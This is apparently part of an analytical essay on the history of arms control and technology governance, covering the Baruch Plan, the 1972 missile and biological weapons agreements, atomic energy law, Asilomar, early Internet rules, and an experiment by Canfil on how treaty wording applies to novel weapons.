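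Zaidi and Dafoe call the plan's failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each probably enough to produce it. Many American officials wanted to keep the bomb to offset the large Soviet army. Stalin was committed to building his own, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have looked like a threat to the Soviets, which is the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe. American policy was also muddled, partly because scientists and politicians were fighting over who should control atomic research at home. Zaidi and Dafoe think that better policymaking would probably not have saved the plan, and that success would have required a much larger change, such as equal military strength on both sides or a Soviet leadership willing to accept second place.

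Some of the Baruch Plan's ideas survived in weaker form. The forum post *you need to know about the baruch plan* notes that the UN commission closed in 1952 and that the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, received far less power. Los Alamos National Laboratory credits the plan with influencing nuclear safeguards, the checks inspectors now make on civilian nuclear material. This resembles Renic and Percy's claim that failed rules can serve as templates, although safeguards rely on inspection, which the Acheson–Lilienthal group had rejected as inadequate.

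### Missiles and missile defences, 1972

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed two agreements in Moscow. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited each side to two sites for shooting down incoming missiles, later reduced to one. A five-year Interim Agreement froze the number of land-based launchers for long-range missiles and capped the number on submarines.

Maurer's account of the ABM Treaty shows how the pursuit of advantage can produce equal limits. The Soviet Union had a missile defence system around Moscow. President Richard Nixon's defence secretary, Melvin Laird, wanted to build a dozen American sites, because he thought American electronics would produce a better system than any the Soviet Union could make. But the Senate split 50–50 over the first phase in August 1969, and the vice president's vote saved it. Laird and his deputy, David Packard, concluded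 that Congress would pay for two sites at most, so they began to favour a strict treaty that would hold the Soviet Union to the same number. The State Department also wanted strict limits, but on the grounds that missile defences were destabilising.

When Congress later seemed willing to fund more sites, the Defense Department changed its position and asked for four American sites to one Soviet site. The Soviet negotiators insisted on equality, and Nixon eventually accepted it. The treaty gave officials who wanted stability immediate limits, including a ban on testing and deploying new kinds of system. Laird and the other supporters of missile defence won some concessions that kept open the option of building later, since the treaty allowed research and let either side withdraw if its "supreme interests" required it. The United States gave notice of withdrawal in December 2001.

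It is hard to say how much missile defence the treaty prevented. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, quote the historian Lawrence Freedman's view that even without arms control, missile defences would have wasted a great deal of money without changing the strategic balance. American behaviour supports this, since the United States closed its one permitted site in 1976, within months of bringing it into full operation. Congress might have stopped the American programme without a treaty, so the treaty's main effect may have been on Soviet plans, for which the evidence is poorer.

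The Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers but did not limit the number of warheads on each missile. It therefore did not slow either country's development of multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile carry several warheads, each aimed at a separate target. The United States first put MIRVs into service in 1970, and the Soviet Union followed in the middle of the decade. With three warheads each, 550 American Minuteman III missiles carried 1,650 warheads.

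The United States had multiple warheads before the agreement, but the agreement made them more attractive because they were a legal way to increase an arsenal without adding launchers. American negotiators could also accept a freeze that left the Soviet Union with more land-based launchers partly because the United States was ahead in multiple warheads. The ABM Treaty, however, weakened one of the original arguments for multiple warheads, which was that they could overwhelm missile defences, because it removed most of those defences. Both countries deployed the warheads anyway, which suggests that they had other reasons for wanting them.

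This was a bad result for stability. A missile with several accurate warheads can destroy several enemy missiles in their silos and is itself a tempting target, so each side has more reason to fire first. The political scientist Hedley Bull had warned of this kind of problem, citing the naval treaties. Their limits on big-gun ships had encouraged work on carriers and submarines, and he thought limits on intercontinental weapons alone could have a similar effect.

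### Biological weapons, 1972

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature a month before the Moscow agreements. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, so it covers earlier stages of a weapon's life than the missile agreements did. The United States had a large programme until 1969, when Nixon renounced the weapons. The convention made that earlier decision harder to reverse but did not cause it.

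Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the great powers agreed to ban biological weapons because the weapons were of little value to them. Germs could spread to the attacker's own side, and British analysts saw a "negligible additional deterrent effect next to the megaton bomb". Besides serving disarmament, a ban helped countries that already had nuclear weapons keep their advantage, because poorer states might otherwise have used disease as a cheap alternative. The convention had no verification system, and its parties thought verification was impossible. They signed anyway because they did not think a violation would be a critical threat.

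The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its secret programme. Part of the work took place in Biopreparat, which officially made medical products. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme only in 1992.

A rule can redirect competition without ending it. The Biological Weapons Convention helped push the Soviet Union's decades-old weapons programme into hiding, while the American programme stayed closed. Soviet officials now had a strong reason to disguise their work, and the convention included no means for other governments to check.

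### A powerful weapon without a substitute

Emery-Xu and colleagues claim that there is no clear historical case in which major powers limited the development of a powerful weapon without having a ready substitute for it. If they are right, the prospects for limiting the most capable AI by treaty are poor, since it is unlikely to have a substitute. They consider three apparent counterexamples, the Biological Weapons Convention, the Outer Space Treaty and the ABM Treaty, and reject all of them. Their claim should also be tested against the Washington treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993.

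| Agreement | Did it restrict development? | Was the weapon powerful? | Was there a substitute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Partly, through limits on size, guns and construction | Yes | None was ready |
| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | No, it restricted deployment | Doubtful for weapons in orbit | Missiles on land and at sea |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Yes | Disputed | Nuclear weapons |
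| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Partly, by banning tests of new kinds of system | Doubtful at the time | The threat of retaliation |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Yes | Less so for major powers | Nuclear and modern conventional weapons |

The Washington treaty is the strongest counterexample. Emery-Xu and colleagues list it in an appendix but do not discuss it. In 1922 the battleship was the main measure of naval power, and the five signatories had the largest navies in the world. They gave up ships under construction and agreed not to build larger ones. The aircraft carrier would eventually replace the battleship but could not yet do so. Van Tol explains that the bombs of the 1920s could not reliably sink a large warship, and that naval aircraft could not have carried bombs that could.

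A defender of the claim could reply that the powers kept hundreds of thousands of tons of battleships, so they were limiting a weapon they already had rather than renouncing one that only a rival might then acquire. The distinction is fair, but the claim as written is about restricting development, and the article's own categories include caps on technology as well as bans. A better objection is that the treaty lasted less than 15 years. The treaty shows that major powers can agree to such a limit, but that they may abandon it when one of them becomes dissatisfied.

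The Chemical Weapons Convention poses a different kind of problem. Emery-Xu and colleagues say that no arms control treaty since the mid-nineteenth century offers a precedent for verified limits that constrain the major powers. Yet they also cite this convention, to which major powers belong, as a precedent for international verification and describe its inspections as intrusive. The convention avoids contradicting the claim about substitutes only because those powers probably had other weapons that they valued more. Even so, the lack of precedents for verification seems less complete than the article suggests.

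The Soviet biological programme also fits the conclusion better than the explanation. The Soviet Union kept its biological weapons, as the claim would predict if they were valuable. But it already had thousands of nuclear weapons, and if those were a clearly superior substitute, it had little reason to spend heavily on biological ones. Soviet leaders evidently thought biological weapons could do something that nuclear weapons could not, or at least did not want to risk being without them.

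Whether a weapon was "powerful" or had a "ready substitute" is a matter of judgement. As with blinding lasers, the reasoning is circular if that judgement is based on the fact that states gave the weapon up. A fair test would use officials' assessments from before the negotiations, like the British one on biological weapons. On the evidence here, the claim holds for complete and lasting bans on a new weapon of great value. The naval case refutes the broader version, which covers any restriction on development.

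Even the narrower claim rests on few attempts. Suppose major powers had seriously tried five times to ban a powerful and irreplaceable weapon, and each attempt had a one-in-three chance of success. All five would still fail about 13 percent of the time. A record without successes therefore shows that such bans are difficult, but it is only weak evidence that they are impossible.

### Few cases, many causes

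Zaidi and Dafoe describe the attempt to control the atomic bomb as a single observation, because one large shock could have changed the outcome. They recommend studying how people formed beliefs and made decisions during the episode instead of drawing lessons mainly from how it ended. This advice applies to the other cases too. It is hard to tell from the increase alone why carriers multiplied after 1922, but a navy's decision to finish a half-built battlecruiser as a carrier, under a treaty clause written for that purpose, is much harder to explain in other ways.

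Earlier cases also influenced later ones. Sceptics in the Baruch Plan debates cited the naval treaties as proof that an agreement needs firm enforcement. After the Moscow agreements, Congress issued the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan* to prepare for the next round of missile talks. Negotiators were trying to avoid the mistakes of earlier agreements, so three similar failures would not be three independent pieces of evidence.

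People study famous cases more often. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that AI researchers return repeatedly to the early nuclear years and mostly treat the Baruch Plan as a warning. A dramatic failure between two superpowers is easier to find than a modest limit that worked without much attention, but the failure may be less typical.

The surviving records are also uneven. What Laird and Kissinger wrote to their colleagues about missile defence shows that the American government wanted both stability and advantage. Maurer calls the evidence on Soviet motives limited and mixed, and Zaidi and Dafoe concentrate on the United States partly because historians have written less about the Soviet side. Explanations of why the two rivals acted as they did, in both the atomic negotiations and the agreements of 1972, therefore depend mainly on American papers.

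## Rules inside the development process

Treaties between rivals are a small part of governance. Long before governments negotiate over a weapon, someone has to pay for the research, own the equipment, decide who may read the results and take responsibility for accidents. Historians and sociologists of technology study these arrangements, and many conclude that governance is present from the start.

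MacKenzie and Wajcman (1999), in *Introductory essay*, argue against technological determinism, the view that technology changes by its own logic and society then adapts. They accept that technology affects society but deny that technical change comes from outside it. People who describe governance as a develop-deploy-regulate sequence tend to assume that technical change does come from outside society.

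Organisations that start from the same point can develop different technologies. The German company I. G. Farben learned to combine chemicals with hydrogen at high pressure, first to make ammonia, then wood alcohol, and finally petrol from coal. The American company Du Pont took the first two steps but not the third. The German state wanted to fight a war without imported raw materials, and Du Pont had no customer with that need. American and Soviet missile designers both began with the German V-2 and ended up with significantly different missiles.

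Rules can slow innovation without mentioning a technology. Soviet factory managers earned rewards for meeting quarterly output targets, so they avoided new products that would interrupt production. A reform in 1965 tied the rewards to profit instead. But central planners still set prices, and the most profitable goods were old ones that had become cheap to make, so innovation slowed further.

Funding can also sustain a technology's development. The American military paid for early semiconductor electronics when the devices were worse than valves by most commercial standards. It did not fully control the result, however. It wanted smaller electronics, but the integrated circuit eventually succeeded instead of the approach it had first favoured.

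### Atomic energy, 1946 to 1964

The United States passed its first atomic energy law on 1 August 1946, a year after Hiroshima and while the Baruch Plan was still under negotiation. In the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the U.S. Congress admitted that the social and economic effects of civilian atomic energy "cannot now be determined". Despite this ignorance, which Collingridge later described, Congress imposed strict controls and expected to revise them.

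The law created an Atomic Energy Commission and made it the owner of all fissionable material in the country, "now or hereafter produced". The commission also owned every plant that could make enough of the material for a bomb within a reasonable time. Nobody could build or use atomic equipment without a licence, apart from certain research and medical uses. Once a civilian use became practical, the commission had to report on its likely social, political, economic and international effects. It could issue licences only after the report had been before Congress for 90 days.

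The category of "restricted data" extended to information about using fissionable material to produce power. Anyone who disclosed such data in order to injure the United States could face execution, and people needed an FBI background check before they could see it. The law also abolished patents on inventions useful only for making fissionable material or atomic weapons.

These rules came after the atomic bomb but before civilian nuclear power. An experimental reactor in Idaho first generated electricity in December 1951, and the first large American civilian plant, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, started up in December 1957. Congress had already rewritten the law significantly in 1954, as *The McMahon Act* notes. Companies could then own reactors under licence, but the government kept title to the fuel for another ten years. CustomsMobile's notes to the US Code record that a law of 26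 August 1964 removed the finding that national security required government ownership of the fuel.

Companies also wanted protection from liability. Reactor manufacturers said they would not risk bankruptcy from a single accident, and in 1957 the Price–Anderson Act limited what they and the plant operators would have to pay. The manufacturers had an interest in exaggerating their reluctance, so their statements are only moderate evidence that the plants would not have been built without the law.

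It is also hard to know what companies would have built if the state had not owned the nuclear material. The Shippingport reactor grew out of a design for an aircraft carrier, and Calder Hall, Britain's first large nuclear power station, made plutonium for bombs as well as electricity. MacKenzie and Wajcman conclude that governments' interest in bomb material and independent energy supplies closely shaped early reactors. Their conclusion is convincing about the designs, but the state was in charge of every early nuclear programme, so there is no privately developed reactor industry to compare them with.

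Practice could also change while the law stayed almost the same. The 1946 act put a civilian commission in charge of making bombs and let the president decide whether to give any to the armed forces. From the Eisenhower administration onwards, the armed forces held nearly all the bombs, according to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, although the 1954 law barely changed the section on custody.

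### Asilomar, 1975

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, creating recombinant DNA, and to copy it inside bacteria. In July 1974, a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences asked researchers to pause some of this work because nobody knew whether the new organisms might be dangerous. The committee also called for an international meeting, which was held from 24 to 27 February 1975 at the Asilomar Conference Center in California (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*).

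The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* recommended that most experiments resume under one of four levels of containment. The lowest level required little more than laboratory coats and a ban on eating and smoking, while the highest required air locks, showers on leaving, and the filtering or burning of exhaust air. It also recommended deferring some experiments, including those with DNA from highly dangerous microbes or with genes for toxins.

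The participants also wanted safety built into the organisms. They proposed using bacteria that could barely survive outside a laboratory, and inserting the foreign DNA with carriers that could not spread to other hosts. They thought this could make the work safer by "many orders of magnitude", but the organisms still had to be made. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, produced one of them, a strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli* that needed nutrients laboratory staff had to supply. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main government funder of medical research, approved it in 1976 for experiments that required a weakened host. Curtiss designed the strain to meet a safety requirement, which makes it a clear example of a rule becoming part of a technology.

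According to Encyclopedia.com's *Asilomar Conference*, the conference's recommendations became the model for the NIH's guidelines. The guidelines had force because scientists who ignored them could lose their grants. They did not bind companies spending their own money or the Soviet biological weapons programme, which was then expanding in secret. The Asilomar rules therefore restrained competition among scientists who shared a funder, which is much easier than restraining rival states.

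The participants asked for the strictest protection at the beginning, with rules that could be relaxed or tightened as knowledge improved. The NIH loosened its guidelines considerably within a few years, so early domestic rules do not always become locked in, although *A theory of international technology regulation* predicts that rules between states will.

### The Internet, 1969 to 1997

Early users of the Internet had to follow quite a few rules, although it is often cited as a technology that grew up without them. The US Defense Department paid for ARPANET, the network from which the Internet developed, and connected its first computers in 1969. On 1 January 1983, the department made every computer on the network switch to TCP/IP, a set of standards that lets separate networks exchange data. The National Science Foundation, which funds academic research, required the same standards on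 the national network it built for universities in the mid-1980s.

By contrast, British universities' shared network, JANET, opened in 1984 with its own national standards and began offering a TCP/IP service only in 1991. The comparison suggests that a funder's rule could determine what kind of network a country built, but that separate national standards could not last, because a network is more useful when it connects to everyone else's.

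The NSF also reserved its main network for research and education and excluded most commercial traffic. This gave businesses a reason to build and pay for their own networks, and by 1991 several commercial operators had connected theirs to one another. In 1992 Congress gave the NSF more freedom to carry other traffic, and the agency closed its main network in April 1995.

The American government then had to decide how to regulate a commercial Internet. In 1995 a New York court had ruled that Prodigy, an online service, could be liable as a publisher for what a user posted, partly because the company screened messages. A service that screened nothing would have been less exposed to liability. Congress reversed this rule in Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which became law on 8 February 1996 as part of a telecommunications act. Section 230 prevented online services from being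 treated as the publishers of other people's posts, and it protected services that removed objectionable material in good faith.

The same act made it a crime to show indecent material to minors online, but the Supreme Court struck down most of that restriction on 26 June 1997. Five days later the Clinton administration published *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, which said that the private sector should lead and that governments should avoid undue restrictions.

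Section 230 preceded much of what people now use on the Internet, including Facebook by eight years and YouTube by nine, although counting rules from 1996 puts regulation 27 years after the Internet itself. Those companies could accept posts from millions of strangers without checking each one first, which would have been much riskier under the Prodigy ruling. Light regulation was a deliberate decision about liability, and it influenced what companies built.

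### How missile accuracy became a goal

In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of missile guidance, MacKenzie argues that nuclear missiles became more accurate only because people in particular organisations wanted accuracy, paid for it and persuaded others that it was possible. The improvement was not, in his view, a natural or inevitable result of technical progress. On this account, institutions had choices even in weapons development, where the risk that a rival will punish mistakes might seem to leave them less room to choose.

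Engineers measure a missile's accuracy by its circular error probable, the radius of the circle around the target within which half of the warheads would land. For a warhead of explosive yield *Y* and circular error *C*, a standard measure of its power to destroy a hardened target is

*Y*^(2/3) / *C*²

Halving the error has the same effect as making the explosion eight times as large. The added accuracy is valuable against a missile silo but makes little difference against a city, because cities are large and fragile.

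The US Air Force wanted to be able to destroy Soviet missile silos, and its land-based missiles became steadily more accurate. The navy built its first submarine missile, Polaris, mainly to threaten cities, and cared more about reliability and getting the missile to sea quickly than about accuracy. It did not deploy a submarine missile designed to destroy hardened silos until Trident II, in 1990. Airlines used related guidance technology to navigate. Once it was accurate enough to find an airport, they wanted it to be cheaper and more reliable, not more accurate.

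The air force and the navy faced the same Soviet rival, so rivalry alone can't explain why they wanted different levels of missile accuracy. Physics explains part of the difference. A missile fired from a moving submarine is harder to aim, because the crew must first know exactly where the submarine is. But this does not explain why the navy made accuracy a low priority for so long. In a book passage that Beauman (2020) reproduces, MacKenzie compares nuclear politics to the politics of any office, which seems "intricate, devious, and boring" to outsiders. The air force needed a mission that submarines could not perform, and the laboratories had built their reputations on precision, so both had reasons to ask for more accuracy.

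An accuracy requirement is a form of governance because it directs what engineers build, but it is very different from a safety rule, and in this case it made the weapons more threatening.

### Technical and social order together

Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law, argues in *Co-production* that scientific ideas and technologies evolve together with the institutions and identities that give them practical effect. *States of Knowledge* (Jasanoff, 2004) gives the fullest account of this idea.

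The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, for example, defined fissionable material as plutonium, enriched uranium, and anything else that the Atomic Energy Commission determined could release a lot of energy through a chain reaction. Such a determination would be a statement about physics, but it would also transfer ownership of the material to the state and turn some researchers' notes into restricted data. It would therefore be artificial to ask whether the technical or the legal category came first.

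Co-production is useful for noticing connections of this kind but less useful for explaining differences, because it does not predict when institutions will have more influence than technology, or the reverse. If the two always develop together, co-production is better evidence against both simple sequences than for either governance or competitive development coming first.

### Competition over the long run

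In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe offered a partial defence of technological determinism. He accepted that people and institutions shape technologies in individual projects, but argued that over longer periods and across many societies, military and economic competition limits which choices survive.

The mechanism resembles natural selection. Societies adopt different technologies and ways of organising themselves, and some of these bring wealth or military power. Societies that reject them may lose wars, fall behind economically or decide to copy their rivals. The competitive technologies eventually spread, whether or not most people would prefer to live without them.

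Whether a ban on a technology seems to work depends heavily on the time scale. Suppose a country bans a technology that would have made its economy grow 2 percentage points faster each year. After ten years, a rival without the ban will have gained about 20 percent on it. After 50 years, the rival's economy will have grown to more than two and a half times its initial size relative to the country's. A historian looking at the whole period might conclude that the ban was doomed, even though it would have looked successful after the first decade.

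Firearms arrived in Japan with Portuguese traders in 1543, and Japanese armies soon used them in large numbers. In the 17th century the Tokugawa shoguns, who had ended the civil wars, restricted gun-making. They were able to do so because no foreign power could then exploit the restriction. American warships arrived in 1853, and within a few decades Japan had rearmed with Western weapons.

In Europe the influence of guns is more disputed. Historians broadly agree that warfare grew in scale and had greater effects on society, but *Guns and Government* (2017), a comparison of Europe and Japan, describes a debate over whether gunpowder weapons were the main cause. *No True Scotland*, a blog post by criticalmaas on premodern societies that developed technology in surprising ways, argues that more paths were workable than people tend to assume. It also considers whether much can be learned from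 such cases about the modern world, where rivals are in closer contact.

Dafoe's argument and the historical studies are more compatible than they first appear. MacKenzie and Wajcman themselves write that the threat of war forces technical change, because falling behind is expected to lead to defeat. The 1946 atomic law, which made civilian development subject to "the paramount objective of assuring the common defense and security", came before nuclear power stations but resulted from military competition.

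Selection also requires results. Armies learn from battle whether a rifle works well, and companies learn from sales whether a product appeals to buyers. Nobody has fought a war between two nuclear-armed states with long-range missiles, so no defeat has shown that a missile was too inaccurate. The air force and the navy acted on their own beliefs about such a war. Dafoe's mechanism should therefore be weakest for weapons that states build but never use, which leaves more room for institutions and norms.

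### Norms that followed use

Some of the strongest norms about weapons formed after people had used the weapons. The chemical weapons taboo is only a partial example, since Price traces it to the 1899 ban as well as to the experience of gas in the First World War. The main armies in Europe did not use gas in battle during the Second World War, but fear of retaliation could also explain this, since both sides had large stocks.

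Nuclear weapons are a clearer example, because no specific rule against them existed in 1945. Nina Tannenwald's *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) traces how American officials came to regard their use as unacceptable. In 1945 most of those involved saw the bomb as a legitimate weapon. By 1953 John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, was telling colleagues that they would somehow have to destroy the taboo on using it. Dulles wanted to be free to use the weapons and had no reason to invent an obstacle, so his remark is good evidence that the norm already existed.

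Tannenwald argues that fear of retaliation can't fully explain why the United States refrained from using nuclear weapons in Korea and Vietnam, where the forces it was fighting had none. The Soviet Union might still have retaliated on its allies' behalf, and many targets were unsuitable, so the taboo against using nuclear weapons was probably one cause among several. The taboo also did little to limit development, as American and Soviet arsenals grew enormously while it became stronger.

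These cases show that strong norms can form later even without early rules, and the use of autonomous weapons may now be forming norms in a similar way. Governance can also come earlier for one kind of conduct than for another. The United States regulated the ownership of nuclear material within a year of the first bomb, but the taboo on using the bomb took much longer to form.

### Is the claim empty?

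The history of atomic energy, recombinant DNA and the Internet seems to support the view that governance comes first. A critic can reply that the result was guaranteed by the definition. The objection runs as follows:

1. Governance includes any rule, institution or settled practice that constrains or directs a technology.
2. Every development project has funding and owners, and takes place under some body of law.
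3. Funding, ownership and law always constrain or direct what the developers do.
4. Governance therefore precedes every technology.
5. A claim that is true of every technology cannot explain why one turned out differently from another.

The second premise is close to true. Even the hobbyists who helped create the personal computer bought parts with their own money and lived under property law. The third premise is weaker, because a patron may pay for research without caring about the result, and a law may apply to a laboratory without affecting anything done there. A defender could therefore avoid the conclusion by saying that some projects have very little governance, but would then have to give up the general claim, because governance would come first only in some cases.

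The fifth premise is the important one, and it is correct. If ordinary funding and ownership count as governance, governance can never come late. The claim that competition comes first becomes just as empty if every ambition to do better than someone else counts as competition.

The best reply is to name a specific rule and ask what people would have built without it. The answer could be "the same thing", in which case the claim would be false. Answering the question also requires evidence, such as a similar project that did not have the rule.

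| Specific rule | What people would probably have built without it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| NIH requirement for weakened bacteria in some experiments | Similar experiments in ordinary laboratory strains | Scientists used ordinary strains before the pause |
| NSF requirement for TCP/IP | Perhaps a university network with other standards, at least for a time | Britain built one |
| Air force demand for accuracy | Land-based missiles that missed by more | The navy and the airlines set other goals |
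| State ownership of fissionable material, 1946 | Unclear | No early nuclear industry developed without state control |
| Ordinary contract law | No particular difference | Rival projects in many fields work under it |

The first rule easily passes the test, because Curtiss made a new organism to satisfy it. The network standard passes for the 1980s but perhaps not for later decades, when Britain adopted TCP/IP too. State ownership of nuclear material was by far the most sweeping rule in the table, but its effect on design is among the hardest to establish. Contract law fails the test, so it should not count as evidence that governance came first. The test could also be applied to export limits that lead a company to redesign its computer chips to stay just below them.

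The test shows whether a rule was a cause, but not where the rule came from. The NIH requirement arose from scientists' worries about their own experiments, while the air force's demand for accuracy arose partly from rivalry with the Soviet Union and partly from rivalry with the navy. Both rules shaped what engineers or biologists built, but only the NIH requirement is a good example of governance that did not begin as a competitive move.

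## An experiment on whether old rules cover new weapons

A rule can govern a technology its drafters never imagined if people later agree that it applies. The 1907 ban on attacking undefended towns "by whatever means" covered aircraft, but the 1899 declaration against gas shells did not cover gas released from cylinders. Canfil (2026) argues in *Convergent Flexibility* that whether an old rule extends to new technology depends in large part on how general its wording is.

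### Specific, vague and general rules

Canfil uses a distinction from linguistics to argue that whether precise rules work better than imprecise ones depends on the kind of imprecision. Political scientists have usually assumed that precise rules work best, because imprecise ones leave room for evasion. A vague rule has unclear boundaries, so opposite readings can be equally plausible. A general rule names a broad category, and readers can decide whether it covers something new by asking if the new thing is a type of what the rule names. A specific rule lists particular cases and doesn't cover any that its drafters left out.

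Suppose a town had restricted traffic in its park in 1885, a year before the first motor car.

| Wording | The rule of 1885 | Does it cover the car of 1886? |
|---|---|---|
| Specific | No horse-drawn carriages | No, because a car has no horse |
| Vague | Nothing too fast | Drivers and walkers will disagree |
| General | No vehicles | Yes, because a car is a type of vehicle |

The ban on vehicles comes from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who used it to show that even a plain word has doubtful cases, such as roller skates. Canfil accepts that a rule can be both vague and general, but expects generality to matter more than vagueness when something new appears. International law generally permits whatever no rule prohibits, so a broader prohibition leaves fewer gaps to exploit.

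The state that invents a technology usually wants old rules read narrowly, because if one applies, the state has to answer accusations of cheating. Otherwise, its rivals have to persuade it to negotiate a new rule.

### The satellite contest

To test the theory, Canfil recruited 450 advanced law students and lawyers through national security law societies at five American law schools. About a third were not American, and 41 percent reported experience practicing law. They competed for about $25,000 in prizes by writing a legal brief about a fictional treaty in 2039. The treaty allowed each country 1,000 "restricted" satellites. One country had invented a satellite called XNS, and deploying it would break the treaty if it counted as restricted.

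Canfil used two versions each of the technology, the treaty and the client, and assigned the eight combinations at random. In the ordinary version, XNS differed only slightly from earlier satellites. In the novel version, it orbited the combined gravity of the Earth, Sun and Moon on a path that never quite repeated. The specific treaty defined orbits by a "planetary barycenter", a planet's centre of mass, while the imprecise treaty referred to a "gravitational centerpoint". The client was either a neutral registration authority that wanted an unbiased assessment or the government that had invented XNS and called it a top national priority.

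Participants said whether XNS was restricted and how confident they were. Canfil combined the answers into a seven-point scale, in effect from −3 (certainly permitted) to 3 (certainly restricted). The article gives p-values for the main estimates, and these p-values limit how wide or narrow the confidence intervals can be.

| Comparison | Estimate in points | p-value | What this implies for the 95% interval |
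|---|---|---|---|
| Specific treaty, ordinary satellite | +1.66 | Below 0.001 | Entirely above 0.6 |
| Specific treaty combined with novel satellite | −4.84 | Below 0.001 | Entirely below −1.9 |
| Government client instead of neutral one | −0.27 | Above 0.1 | At least as wide as −0.60 to 0.05 |

The figure of −4.84 is best read as the interaction term in Canfil's regression, which is the change in the effect of specific wording when the satellite is novel. It cannot be an average answer, because the scale stops at −3. If it is the interaction term, specific wording made lawyers about 1.7 points more restrictive towards the ordinary satellite and 3.2 points more permissive towards the novel one. With the imprecise treaty, they tended to restrict both.

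The briefs help explain the scores. Lawyers with the imprecise treaty argued by analogy that the new satellite fell within its drafters' intent. Those with the specific treaty typically wrote that only a formal amendment could restrict it. Among the lawyers who recommended restriction, those advising the neutral authority relied more on the plain meaning of the text, while those advising the government emphasized its credibility and legitimacy more.

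Canfil reports no main result that went against the theory, but the experiment tested some parts of it less strongly than others. The imprecise treaty contained two general provisions and two vague ones, so the experiment never measured vagueness alone. Canfil mixed them to make the test harder, since vagueness should have divided the lawyers. The mixture still led to restrictive readings on average, which is evidence that general wording has a strong effect, but not that vague wording causes disputes. The design also partly guaranteed the result for specific wording, because a treaty about planetary centres contains little that applies to a satellite that does not orbit a planet, and a careful reader should notice that.

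The client's small effect was less predictable, but the interval still allows a shift of half a point towards the government's preferred answer. The judges, one of them a senior law professor, also scored briefs on logic and persuasiveness, so a far-fetched argument would probably have lost the contest. A government determined to launch might have welcomed such an argument.

### Tear gas and novichok

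Canfil pairs the experiment with two disputes over chemical weapons. The Geneva Protocol of 1925, which is less than 350 words long, bans the use in war of poisonous gases and "all analogous liquids, materials or devices". Between 1958 and 1962, the United States developed tear gases much stronger than those police used. American officials classed these gases as "riot control agents", along with DM, an older compound that causes nausea and was known to kill at least 1 to 2 percent of people exposed to it. In March 1965, news broke that American and South Vietnamese forces had used such gases in combat.

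American officials replied that tear gas was more humane than ordinary weapons, and the defense secretary, Robert McNamara, walked through a cloud of it to show that the effects soon passed. But the protocol made no exception for gases that do not kill. Even close allies complained, and President Lyndon Johnson barred the army from using the gases without his approval. The United States had not yet ratified the protocol. President Richard Nixon wanted to do so in 1969 to gain influence over talks on a new treaty, but a government review found that opinion probably favoured the restrictive reading. Only Australia, which also had troops in Vietnam, and Portugal, which was fighting colonial wars in Africa, would openly support the American reading.

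In 1975 President Gerald Ford renounced the first use of riot control agents in war, which cleared the way for ratification. His order kept exceptions for some defensive uses, such as rescuing downed aircrew, and presented the change as national policy instead of a legal duty. American troops had also been out of Vietnam for two years. The concession was therefore narrower than Canfil suggests in citing it as evidence that a short, general rule withstood a new technology after more than 40 years. The protocol's wording made the American position hard to defend, but it did not prevent the use of tear gas in Vietnam, the war that started the dispute.

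The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 runs to more than 200 pages and lists particular chemicals. The lists did not include novichok, a family of nerve agents that the Soviet Union had secretly developed. According to Canfil, an explicit aim of the programme was to find a legal way around the treaty. In March 2018 someone used novichok to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. Both survived.

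The convention bans using toxic chemicals as weapons, whether or not they are on its lists, which mainly determine what states must declare and open to inspection. Canfil therefore overstates the gap when he argues that other states could not accuse Russia of breaking the convention because novichok was not listed. Eleven days after the poisoning, Britain, France, Germany and the United States jointly stated that use of such a weapon by a member would be a clear violation. Russia denied involvement instead of arguing that novichok was legal.

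The lists did fail in the way Canfil describes. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two chemical families, defined broadly enough to include at least 300 billion possible molecules. Russia's version of the same two families covered seven molecules. The additions took effect in June 2020, more than two years after the attack. Two months later, someone poisoned the Russian dissident Alexei Navalny with a related agent that was still not on the lists. The convention's general part therefore covered the new weapon that its specific lists missed. This supports Canfil's theory, but not the claim that the convention as a whole had a loophole.

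Novichok also shows that a rule can influence development without restraining it. If Canfil is right about the programme's aim, the expected treaty helped direct chemists towards compounds it would not list. Canfil mentions a similar effect of the Versailles treaty, which encouraged Germany to invest in rockets by limiting its conventional weapons.

### What this means for the pacing problem

The wording of the fictional treaty affected how lawyers treated the novel satellite, which is good evidence that law's lag behind technology depends partly on drafting. In an earlier dissertation, *System Shocks*, Canfil similarly found that only some of the technologies that disrupt military affairs also disrupt the law. For example, American lasers became controversial under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, while nobody contested the legality of stealth aircraft.

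A drawback of general wording is that lawyers were less sure it covered the ordinary satellite. States may also prefer narrow wording for selfish reasons. Canfil expects a state confident of a lasting technological lead to favour rules that may not cover new inventions. Belief in the pacing problem could make matters worse if governments respond to each surprise by writing more specific rules or abandoning the old ones.

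The experiment does not show that states will obey an old rule once their lawyers say it applies, because the participants only gave advice and nobody had to give up a real satellite. Canfil acknowledges that some technologies may be too valuable to renounce and that governments differ in how they use lawyers. In the United States, a 2025 executive order forbade government lawyers to contradict the president or the attorney general on questions of law. Many government lawyers have since resigned or lost their jobs.

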